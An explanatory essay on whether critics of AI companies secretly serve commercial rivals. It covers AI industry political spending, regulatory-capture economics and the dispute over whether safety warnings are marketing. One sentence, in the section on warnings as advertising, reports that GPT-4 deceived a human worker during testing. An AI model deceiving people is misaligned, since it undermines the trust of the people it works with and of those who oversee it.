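# Are critics of AI companies serving commercial rivals? Funding, motives and evidence in the fight over AI regulation

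## What is the suspicion about critics of AI companies?

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and a wide range of people want governments to restrain them. Legislators write bills, nonprofit groups petition state officials, researchers resign and publish warnings, and some of the companies ask for regulation themselves. The targets of this criticism often reply that their critics serve a commercial rival, meaning a company or industry that earns more when a given AI company faces restrictions. The rival may be another AI developer or a business that AI threatens.

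The suspicion is that opposition to AI companies which looks external really comes from within the industry, or from a competitor. It resembles the urban legend in which a babysitter gets menacing phone calls and learns that the caller is inside the house. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) used the same image differently, for open warnings from the AI companies' own staff, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibility. Coxon was open about this connection to the industry, whereas the suspicion concerns critics who hide theirs.

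### The parties and their political bodies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark, who ran its policy work in 2025, had both worked at OpenAI. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, later founded a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI czar" in October 2025. By September 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) described him as the former czar, though the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI".

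Much of the money in these disputes moves through two kinds of American political organization. One is the super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates, and must name its donors. Silicon Valley executives and investors launched a super PAC for the AI industry, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the donors. In February 2026, Anthropic put $20 million into a group on the other side, according to Futurism.

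A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work, usually without publicly naming its donors. Critics call such funding "dark money". Philip Dowdell, in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, uses that label for Build American AI, a group he connects to Brockman and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anyone can look up a super PAC's donors, but outsiders usually can't do the same for a 501(c)(4) group, so a charge about its hidden backers is hard to prove or refute.

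Even when political donations are public, people can disagree about whether they represent the donor's views or the company's. Dave Kasten, a Washington policy strategist quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. Some OpenAI employees reply that people should judge the company by its own public statements. Others have given money to the side opposing the super PAC, which OpenAI's president backs, the business magazine Inc. (2026) reported. In May 2026, employees also pressed the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, about its relationship with the group. These disagreements make an accusation of serving "OpenAI's interest" somewhat ambiguous.

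Much of the fight over AI regulation is about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can replace the state rules with a national standard or simply block them. In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them, and the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

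### Four claims in one

The charge that a critic serves a rival usually combines four claims: the rival funds the critic, the critic acts in order to advance the rival's interest, the rule the critic wants would benefit the rival, and the critic's argument is wrong. The accuser often leaves the audience to infer the fourth. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false, as an invented case shows.

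Suppose two companies, Northgate and Pell, sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. A retired pharmacist campaigns for a law that would require an outside laboratory to test every such chatbot before it is sold. Northgate accuses the pharmacist of working for Pell.

Pell did give the campaign $50,000, but the motive that Northgate alleges is missing. The pharmacist published the same proposal two years before Pell existed, and has since refused Pell's request to make the test easier.

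Suppose instead that the pharmacist owns shares in Pell and started the campaign to raise their price. Pell's chatbot then does worse than Northgate's in a trial of the test. The pharmacist's motive is as bad as Northgate supposed, but the law would hurt Pell by keeping its chatbot off the market for a year.

Suppose instead that Pell's chatbot passes, Northgate's fails, and Pell picks up the customers. The rule then does benefit the rival, but Pell's profit doesn't affect the pharmacist's argument, which was that Northgate's chatbot gives a wrong children's dose in one answer out of forty. Anyone who asks it the same questions gets the same result.

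Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Bank records or a donor list can settle whether a critic was paid. Motive is harder to establish, and the best clue is often what the critic said before receiving any money. Establishing who benefits requires working out which firms would bear the rule's costs and which could easily absorb them. A speaker's interest may be a reason to check an argument more carefully, but whether the argument is true still depends on the evidence about chatbots and doses.

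### OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was planning to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered on May 15 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

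The lawyers wrote in their letter that many of OpenAI's most powerful detractors, Musk included, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters" and "have sponsored a false narrative about OpenAI to advance their own commercial interests". They pointed out that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI and in February had offered $97.4 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit, a bid they called a sham by "a financially motivated competitor". They also disclosed that OpenAI's recent investors had made their money conditional on a change of structure. If so, OpenAI would have lost capital had a regulator blocked the change, and xAI could well have gained. The lawyers make a decent case that Musk stood to benefit and at least an arguable one about his motive.

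The lawyers wrote only that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". That is a claim of resemblance, and a union and a billionaire can have unrelated reasons for arguing that OpenAI has breached a charitable trust. The lawyers thanked the group for its "critical work", and although the word "sponsored" hints at payment, they identified no petitioner whom Musk had paid. OpenAI later subpoenaed nonprofit critics to look for such links. In most of the letter, the lawyers argued the merits rather than motive, saying that the nonprofit would keep control and that its charitable assets, chiefly its stakes in the business, had never gone to private purposes.

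In one footnote, OpenAI's lawyers objected to a similar accusation against the company's own staff. The petitioners had attributed the staff's support for Sam Altman, the chief executive whom OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated in November 2023, to the employees' financial stakes in the company. The lawyers called this an "outrageous claim" with "zero support" and saw no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. Their objection was reasonable, because owning a stake shows that a person would benefit but does not show why the person spoke. The same standard would protect the petitioners, whose alleged link to a competitor was much weaker than a shareholding.

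### Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

Five months after OpenAI's lawyers accused outsiders of repeating a competitor's case, Sacks accused a competitor directly. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a conference speech in Berkeley. In it, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and admitted to being "deeply afraid". Clark made the fairly mild proposal that the public should force AI companies to share data about jobs, users' mental health and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

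Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when industry, through its influence on policymakers, obtains a policy that serves a private interest against the public interest. Sacks added that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

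Sacks alleged that Anthropic had a self-interested motive and benefited from its warnings. His accusation doesn't involve a rival paying a critic, since Anthropic is both. The word "fear-mongering" also implies that the warnings are untrue, because warning people of a real danger would not ordinarily be called that.

The post came out of the fight over state laws. Anthropic had called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). After the moratorium was defeated, the company endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. No other major AI company publicly supported the bill, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*; OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic's unusual support for one law doesn't make it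 mainly responsible for what fifty legislatures were doing, and Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence for that part of the charge.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem", and compared transparency requirements to the labels on food and medicine.

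Amodei (2025) gave the fuller answer on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then about $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them "makes no sense for us". He repeated that a uniform federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws.

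The exemption is a good reply to what Sacks wrote, which was about startups, but it doesn't settle whether such a rule costs Anthropic less than it costs other large developers. The remark about customers may be correct, but it is an odd defense because it answers a charge of self-interest by pointing to another self-interest.

Observers disagreed about Anthropic's motives, and some had interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, praised Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, as Fortune (2025) noted. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere but still called the company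 hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can manage. In his post, Sacks did not allow for the possibility that the employees were sincere and the company benefited anyway.

The charge continued after the exchange. In July 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or modify them (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In August he argued that a regulator for AI would work like a "DMV", the state office where Americans queue for driving licenses, and would handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). That objection is to the regulation itself and doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. By October the argument had returned to Anthropic's finances. Doescher (2026) contended in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for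 Anthropic to stay on top* that the company needed AI to keep its "effective oligopoly".

### The same charge in reverse

Supporters of regulation say much the same about their opponents. Clark wrote in his essay, a day before Sacks answered it, that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. Gizmodo used the word "capture" against Sacks. While he was advising the White House, his venture firm, Craft Ventures, had led or joined a $22 million investment in a company selling AI tools to federal contractors. Sacks and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI holdings.

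In Futurism's *Take This Job*, John O'Farrell, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses "a handful of billionaires" of spending nine figures, apparently to stop debates about regulation from developing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favors regulating AI, complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, which Axios reported, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Bores has faced a similar charge himself. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, a spokesman for the industry's super PAC described him as a tool of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members fear catastrophe from AI. This is a charge of hidden influence, but so far it doesn't involve a commercial rival.

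In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the story that AI safety advocates run a paid influence campaign. Johnston was not a neutral observer, since he wrote for an outlet of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. He conceded that many well-funded groups were also working to spread warnings about AI, and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

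## How can a company gain from rules on its own industry?

Regulation usually costs the regulated companies money, so anyone who accuses a company of wanting rules for profit has to explain how the rules would make it money. Economists worked out the main explanations between 1971 and 1983, using airlines, oil refiners and bootleggers as examples.

### Stigler on regulation that an industry acquires

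George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Governments have a power to compel people that no company has, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use it: to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices.

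A rule that keeps competitors out is often worth more to a company than a cash subsidy. American oil refiners benefited from import quotas that cost the public about $5 billion a year, although Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion from the Treasury would have suited them just as well. He thought they preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Airlines were similarly protected, as the federal board that licensed them had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

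Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little, and learning about it would take more effort than the loss is worth. The industry stands to gain a lot and can offer a political party votes and money.

In Stigler's theory, small firms tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil quotas, the smallest refineries got 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8 percent. A legislature writing AI rules might favor startups in the same way, so a large developer that sought the rules might not benefit. Stigler also tested the theory on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and veterinarians, and admitted that the results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket listed his most famous sentence, about industries acquiring regulation, as the first of the article's weaknesses because it is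 overstated. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him.

### Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler had little to say about people who want a rule on principle. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle made them one of the two groups in his explanation of regulation. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and expected to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and occasionally feared he would succeed in removing them.

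His explanation took its name from two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they gained customers when the bars were closed. Politicians could defend the laws with the Baptists' reasons, so the bootleggers never had to justify their interest in the profits.

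Yandle's idea does not require the two groups to meet, or the bootleggers to pay the Baptists. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, has applied the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the biggest developers as potential bootleggers. The institute considers many of the advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of directly trying to capture regulators. The developers might well want protection from competition. Technical leadership has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has dropped by roughly 80 percent since 2023.

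That account of motive is reasonable, but the institute makes its case "regardless of the actual magnitude" of AI's risks. If the risks are large, a law that happens to protect big developers could still be worth having. The institute therefore needs a separate argument about how large the risks are to support its preferred alternative, private standards and insurance.

### Salop and Scheffman on rivals' costs

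Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out how much a rule has to hurt a competitor before it is profitable, which neither Stigler nor Yandle did. They started from predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss in the hope of ruining a competitor and raising prices later. That is expensive, and the company may never make the later profits. Raising a competitor's costs works faster, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output even if it stays in business, and the predator can immediately raise its price or take more of the market. They mention government regulation as one way to do this, and note that a compulsory product standard might shut rivals out while costing the predator almost nothing.

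Their model has one large firm that sets the price and a "fringe" of small firms that supply whatever is profitable at that price. The large firm sells to the remaining customers. When a rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less and the price goes up. The large firm is sure to gain if, at its old level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

With the large firm's output held fixed, the price rise is

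ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)]

Here ΔMC is the increase in a small firm's cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the large firm's share of the market. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. The supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which small firms expand their output after the same rise.

Suppose that the large firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 1. The bracket equals 2, so a rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $5. If the rule adds $3 to the large firm's cost per unit, the large firm earns $2 more on each unit. If customers can easily do without the product, ε is high, the price barely rises and the rule leaves the large firm worse off.

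This economic model fits AI imperfectly because it is mainly about costs that rise with each unit sold. Testing an AI model before release is a fixed cost, about the same whether the developer has a thousand subscribers or a million. Hviid and Olczak extended the theory to fixed costs in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. Fixed costs do harm mostly by making small firms unprofitable, so that they close or never open.

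### When the gain exceeds the cost

For a rule that drives small firms out, a simpler condition will do. A large firm gains if

share of rivals' lost revenue that it captures × rivals' lost revenue × its profit margin > its own compliance cost

The margin is the part of each extra dollar of sales that remains after the firm has paid to serve the customer.

Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on outside testing. Ten small developers, each with $15 million in annual revenue, can't afford it and close, leaving $150 million a year in business for others. One large developer captures 60 percent of that, or $90 million, and earns $36 million on it at a 40 percent margin. After paying $20 million for its own testing, it is $16 million a year better off.

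The result depends heavily on the large developer's profit margin and how much of the lost revenue it captures. It breaks even if it captures a third, so three large developers that split the customers evenly would each just cover the cost of their tests. With 60 percent of the customers, it would still lose money at any margin below about 22 percent. The margin matters because the developer pays for computing power every time a customer asks a question.

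If the legislature exempts small developers, none of them closes, so the large developer gains none of their business and is $20 million a year worse off. The same tests can therefore help or hurt a large company depending on one clause about who must take them, which is why thresholds in AI bills get so much attention.

The condition leaves out other ways the tests could help or hurt the large developer. With fewer competitors, it might also charge its existing customers more. If it already has $2 billion in revenue, a one percent price rise brings in another $20 million. But the tests could delay its own products. The condition also doesn't account for why the small developers failed. Perhaps their chatbots were safe and they lacked the money for tests, or perhaps the tests would have caught something dangerous.

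### Licenses, open-weight models, weak rules and delay

Licensing can protect established companies from future competitors. Stigler thought it was an effective barrier because working without a license is a criminal offense. If developers needed government approval to train or release powerful models, established companies that already had lawyers and test results would probably get it sooner than newcomers. People who have not yet founded a company would be poorly placed to object because they rarely have lobbyists. Established companies would also face a risk, since the agency could refuse their models too.

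Limits on open-weight models would hold back a cheaper substitute, as the butter producers' campaign against margarine did. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, said that some open models were "as good without the price tag" and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper ones "existential". Anthropic is more exposed to that risk than most because so many of its customers are businesses, so it could gain from such limits, as Sacks suggested in July 2026. There is also a safety argument for the limits, unrelated to Anthropic's sales, which is that a developer can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them.

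A company can also profit from a weak rule that blocks a stronger one. Suppose state laws are about to cost a developer $50 million a year, and Congress replaces them with a federal standard that costs $10 million. The developer saves $40 million a year without harming any competitor. R Street says one reason AI companies get involved in writing rules is that they expect worse ones if they stay away.

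This route may matter more than the barriers to entry that people usually associate with capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The paper's examples of capture include poor federal policies that displace state ones. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. By their definition, a successful campaign against all AI rules could also be capture if it left the public worse off.

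The cheapest way for a company to gain is probably to delay one specific competitor. If it persuades a regulator or a court to hold up a rival's product, merger or restructuring, it pays for the campaign but has no compliance costs of its own. If the rival would have had $100 million in revenue during the delay, and the company captures a fifth of that at a 40 percent margin, it makes $8 million in profit, which could fund a substantial legal campaign. OpenAI's lawyers implied something similar when they wrote about Musk and the proposed change to OpenAI's structure.

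### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

A company might also profit from talking about danger even if no rule follows. People made this argument in the early years of ChatGPT. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times*, who wrote that "AI doomsaying is absolutely everywhere" and that OpenAI wanted it that way.

The strongest version of the argument is that a company's warnings about AI work as advertising. On this account, customers and investors can't easily measure what an AI model can do, and they discount ordinary boasting. They believe a warning because it sounds like an admission against the company's interest, and they conclude that the product is extremely powerful. The press spreads the message for free. If regulators respond, the company can present itself as the responsible supplier.

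Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that frightening stories about AI may be "the best advertising money can't buy". AI companies publish "system cards", which report how they trained a model and where it failed. The cards resemble the side-effect warnings on medicines, but they are voluntary. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a much-repeated story about the model deceiving a human worker, but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it do so.

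*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the appeal for a business of playing savior by telling customers that its competitors' AI is dangerous and its own is safe. It adds that new rules create a market for businesses that help developers comply. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the researcher Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and dropped that veneer once it no longer served the company's interest.

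A rival has also made this charge. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would not release its Mythos model to the general public because the model was so good at finding security holes in software. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of marketing by fear and compared the approach to announcing a bomb and then selling people the shelter.

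The comparison to selling bomb shelters is only partly fair, because Anthropic reportedly offered some of the protection free. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic was giving its launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, $100 million in usage credits to find and fix vulnerabilities, and donating $4 million to open-source security. Still, free credits are a common way to win large customers, and holding a product back can make it more desirable. Altman also runs Anthropic's most direct competitor, so by his own reasoning, listeners should be wary of his accusation.

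Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, argues that corporations seek regulatory capture by stirring up panic to invite rules that protect existing power. Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, thinks the regulatory capture story is "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he says the same of the advertising story and of the claim that the companies want to distract people from present harms.

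Alexander's most useful point is that fear of AI is common among people who wouldn't profit from a higher price for Anthropic's shares. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. A survey of opinion can't establish that the danger is real. Alexander also points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

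*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes further points against the theory that these warnings are advertising. Its stronger points are that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticized it, was prepared to give up millions of dollars in equity to be able to speak, and that Amodei published a very hopeful essay about AI's future in 2024, when Anthropic was busy raising money. The post also argues that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI don't talk of doom, and would if it sold products. This is weaker, because companies often advertise in different ways to attract different customers, and the post itself begins by naming Musk, of xAI, as one of the people who issue the warnings.

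Anthropic's plan to go public was a sort of test of the theory, because American law requires a company to tell prospective shareholders what could hurt their investment. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that the section ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing lists safety incidents as a threat to the business, along with regulation and damage to the company's reputation.

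This makes the warnings harder to dismiss as sales talk, though lawyers also have reason to list many risks, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. The founders' letter in the same filing presents avoiding AI's dangers as a large part of Anthropic's purpose, which sounds like a selling point. Warnings by Anthropic's current and former staff seem to have been less welcome. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated Coxon's resignation, and the support he got from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, as trouble for the share sale.

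The advertising argument is plausible for particular announcements, especially when a frightening claim accompanies a new product. It doesn't explain well why people came to fear AI, because many did before there was any product to promote. Still, Alexander goes too far in calling the argument "clearly false". He has good evidence that the leaders mean what they say, but sincere warnings can also attract customers.

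### Three rules that companies stood to profit from

A rule can favor large companies and still do more good than harm, a view that *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) attributes to the economist Sam Peltzman. For example, requiring drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective may benefit patients on balance, even though established firms can afford this far more easily than small ones. The balance of good and harm differs widely among laws on refrigerants, cigarettes and toys.

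DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. DuPont resisted limits for about a decade. In 1986 it supported an international cap, and the next year governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a ban.

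By then, DuPont stood to gain from a ban. CFCs were cheap and many companies made them, whereas the substitutes would sell for much more and were harder to develop, and DuPont had the laboratories to do it. The ban was still a good rule. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Molina and Rowland's chemistry was also just as sound earlier, when DuPont had a financial reason to dispute it.

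The American tobacco law of 2009 is a harder case. It let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, banned fruit and candy cigarette flavors, and restricted advertising. Philip Morris, which had about half of the US cigarette market, supported it alongside major health groups, the kind of coalition Yandle described. Its main competitors opposed the bill and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. They had a point, since a smaller brand needs advertising to win smokers away from Marlboro, and the law also required new tobacco products to pass a federal review.

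Whether the law was good depends on its effect on smokers' health, not on Philip Morris's profits. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about one in five in 2009 to roughly one in nine, but taxes, smoking bans and electronic cigarettes all contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the law. The law's review of new products could even do harm if it keeps out products less dangerous than cigarettes.

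In 2007 Mattel recalled large numbers of its Chinese-made toys, many because of lead paint. In 2008 Congress passed a law that set strict lead limits and required outside laboratories to test children's products. The testing was a serious burden for small workshops, because a $1,000 test adds $10 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 100 but only one cent in a batch of 100,000. The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if regulators were satisfied that management couldn't interfere with the results, and in 2009 they approved several of Mattel's.

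So a company that had helped cause the problem gained an advantage over toymakers who had never sold a leaded toy. But the danger to children was real, so repealing the lead limits would have been a poor way to help small businesses. In 2011 Congress kept the limits and let regulators exempt very small manufacturers from some of the outside testing, though not from the tests for lead in paint.

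## Which AI companies spend money on elections and lobbying over AI rules?

Two political networks did most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional midterms. Leading the Future, whose main donors are the president of OpenAI and two investors, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Most of the figures come from the super PACs' reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance.

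### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025. At the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that its supporters included the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads in October 2026 to help candidates who favor data centers.

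Four people gave $75 million of the roughly $76 million that the Leading the Future network's super PACs raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker, lists the gifts from FEC records.

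Lonsdale's share is less clear. The super PAC named him as a main donor, according to NOTUS (2026). But Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) doesn't list him among the lead super PAC's top donors, though its table includes contributions as small as Perplexity's $100,000. He may have given to another part of the network.

The network has announced much larger totals than its super PACs have reported. It said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting its nonprofits, but the lead super PAC reported $50.1 million for that year, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By April 2026 the announced total was more than $140 million. The difference could be money in nonprofits such as Build American AI or unpaid pledges, but outsiders can't tell which.

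The super PACs spent $37.6 million on 50 races. They spent half of it supporting Republicans, 28 percent supporting Democrats, and the other 22 percent, $8.2 million, opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores.

### Public First Action and Anthropic

Public First Action, the group on the other side, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and Anthropic (2026) described it that way when announcing its first gift to the group. It is often misdescribed. Earle (2026), for example, called it a super PAC in the *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. The nonprofit works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans), and Public First (bipartisan). Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the nonprofit.

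Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Between the two gifts, the group said it had raised more than $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given less than a quarter of the total at that point, so Citation Needed's *Networks* is probably wrong to call the company the network's chief funder. The group doesn't name its other donors, though, and they could include people with a stake in Anthropic. Carson has said that $30 million came from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

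In July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. That is a real restriction, but restricted gifts can free up a group's other money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can spend all of its original $30 million on elections and still spend more on education than it had planned.

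Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It had enough money from other donors to do this without Anthropic's, but it is hard to know whether it would have given as much if Anthropic had not been paying for some of its other work.

Anthropic denied that the policies it was funding were for its own benefit, and argued that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. More scrutiny could still benefit Anthropic if it burdened competitors more. Anthropic's better argument is that the transparency rules it wants would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare most small companies.

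### Meta's committees and the larger totals

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, has set up its own committees for state elections. They include Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. The two had spent $1.6 million by March 6, 2026, early in the election year, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026). The same tracker lists $11.3 million for Leading the Future. State races matter to AI companies because, without a federal law, state legislatures write most of the rules.

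Innovation Council Action, a newer group that favors deregulation, has pledged around $100 million. The Next Web (2026) reported that the group's donors include Elon Musk and the Winklevoss twins, who made much of their money in cryptocurrency.

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on political money, found in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the midterms. This figure counts gifts to both sides of the regulation debate, so not all of it went to opposing regulation. It also includes money that the groups had not spent, or had spent on something other than elections. Sataua (2026), citing White's tracker, reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million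 on House and Senate races.

### Gifts from companies, executives and investors

According to the records, most of the money on one side came from individuals, while a large part of the money on the other came from a company. News reports often describe the spending as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the two companies' roles sound more alike than they were.

| Donor | Connection | Recipient | Amount |
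|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections |
| Perplexity | AI company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | OpenAI's president and his wife | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Public First super PAC | $1 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors in OpenAI and other AI companies | Leading the Future | $50 million |
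| Chris Larsen | Investor in Anthropic | Campaigning for Bores | About $3.5 million pledged |

A gift from a company's own funds is the best evidence of what the company wants, because its managers chose to spend the money that way. Anthropic therefore can't dismiss its $40 million gift as one person's private politics. The gift doesn't show whether the managers acted on principle, for profit, or both.

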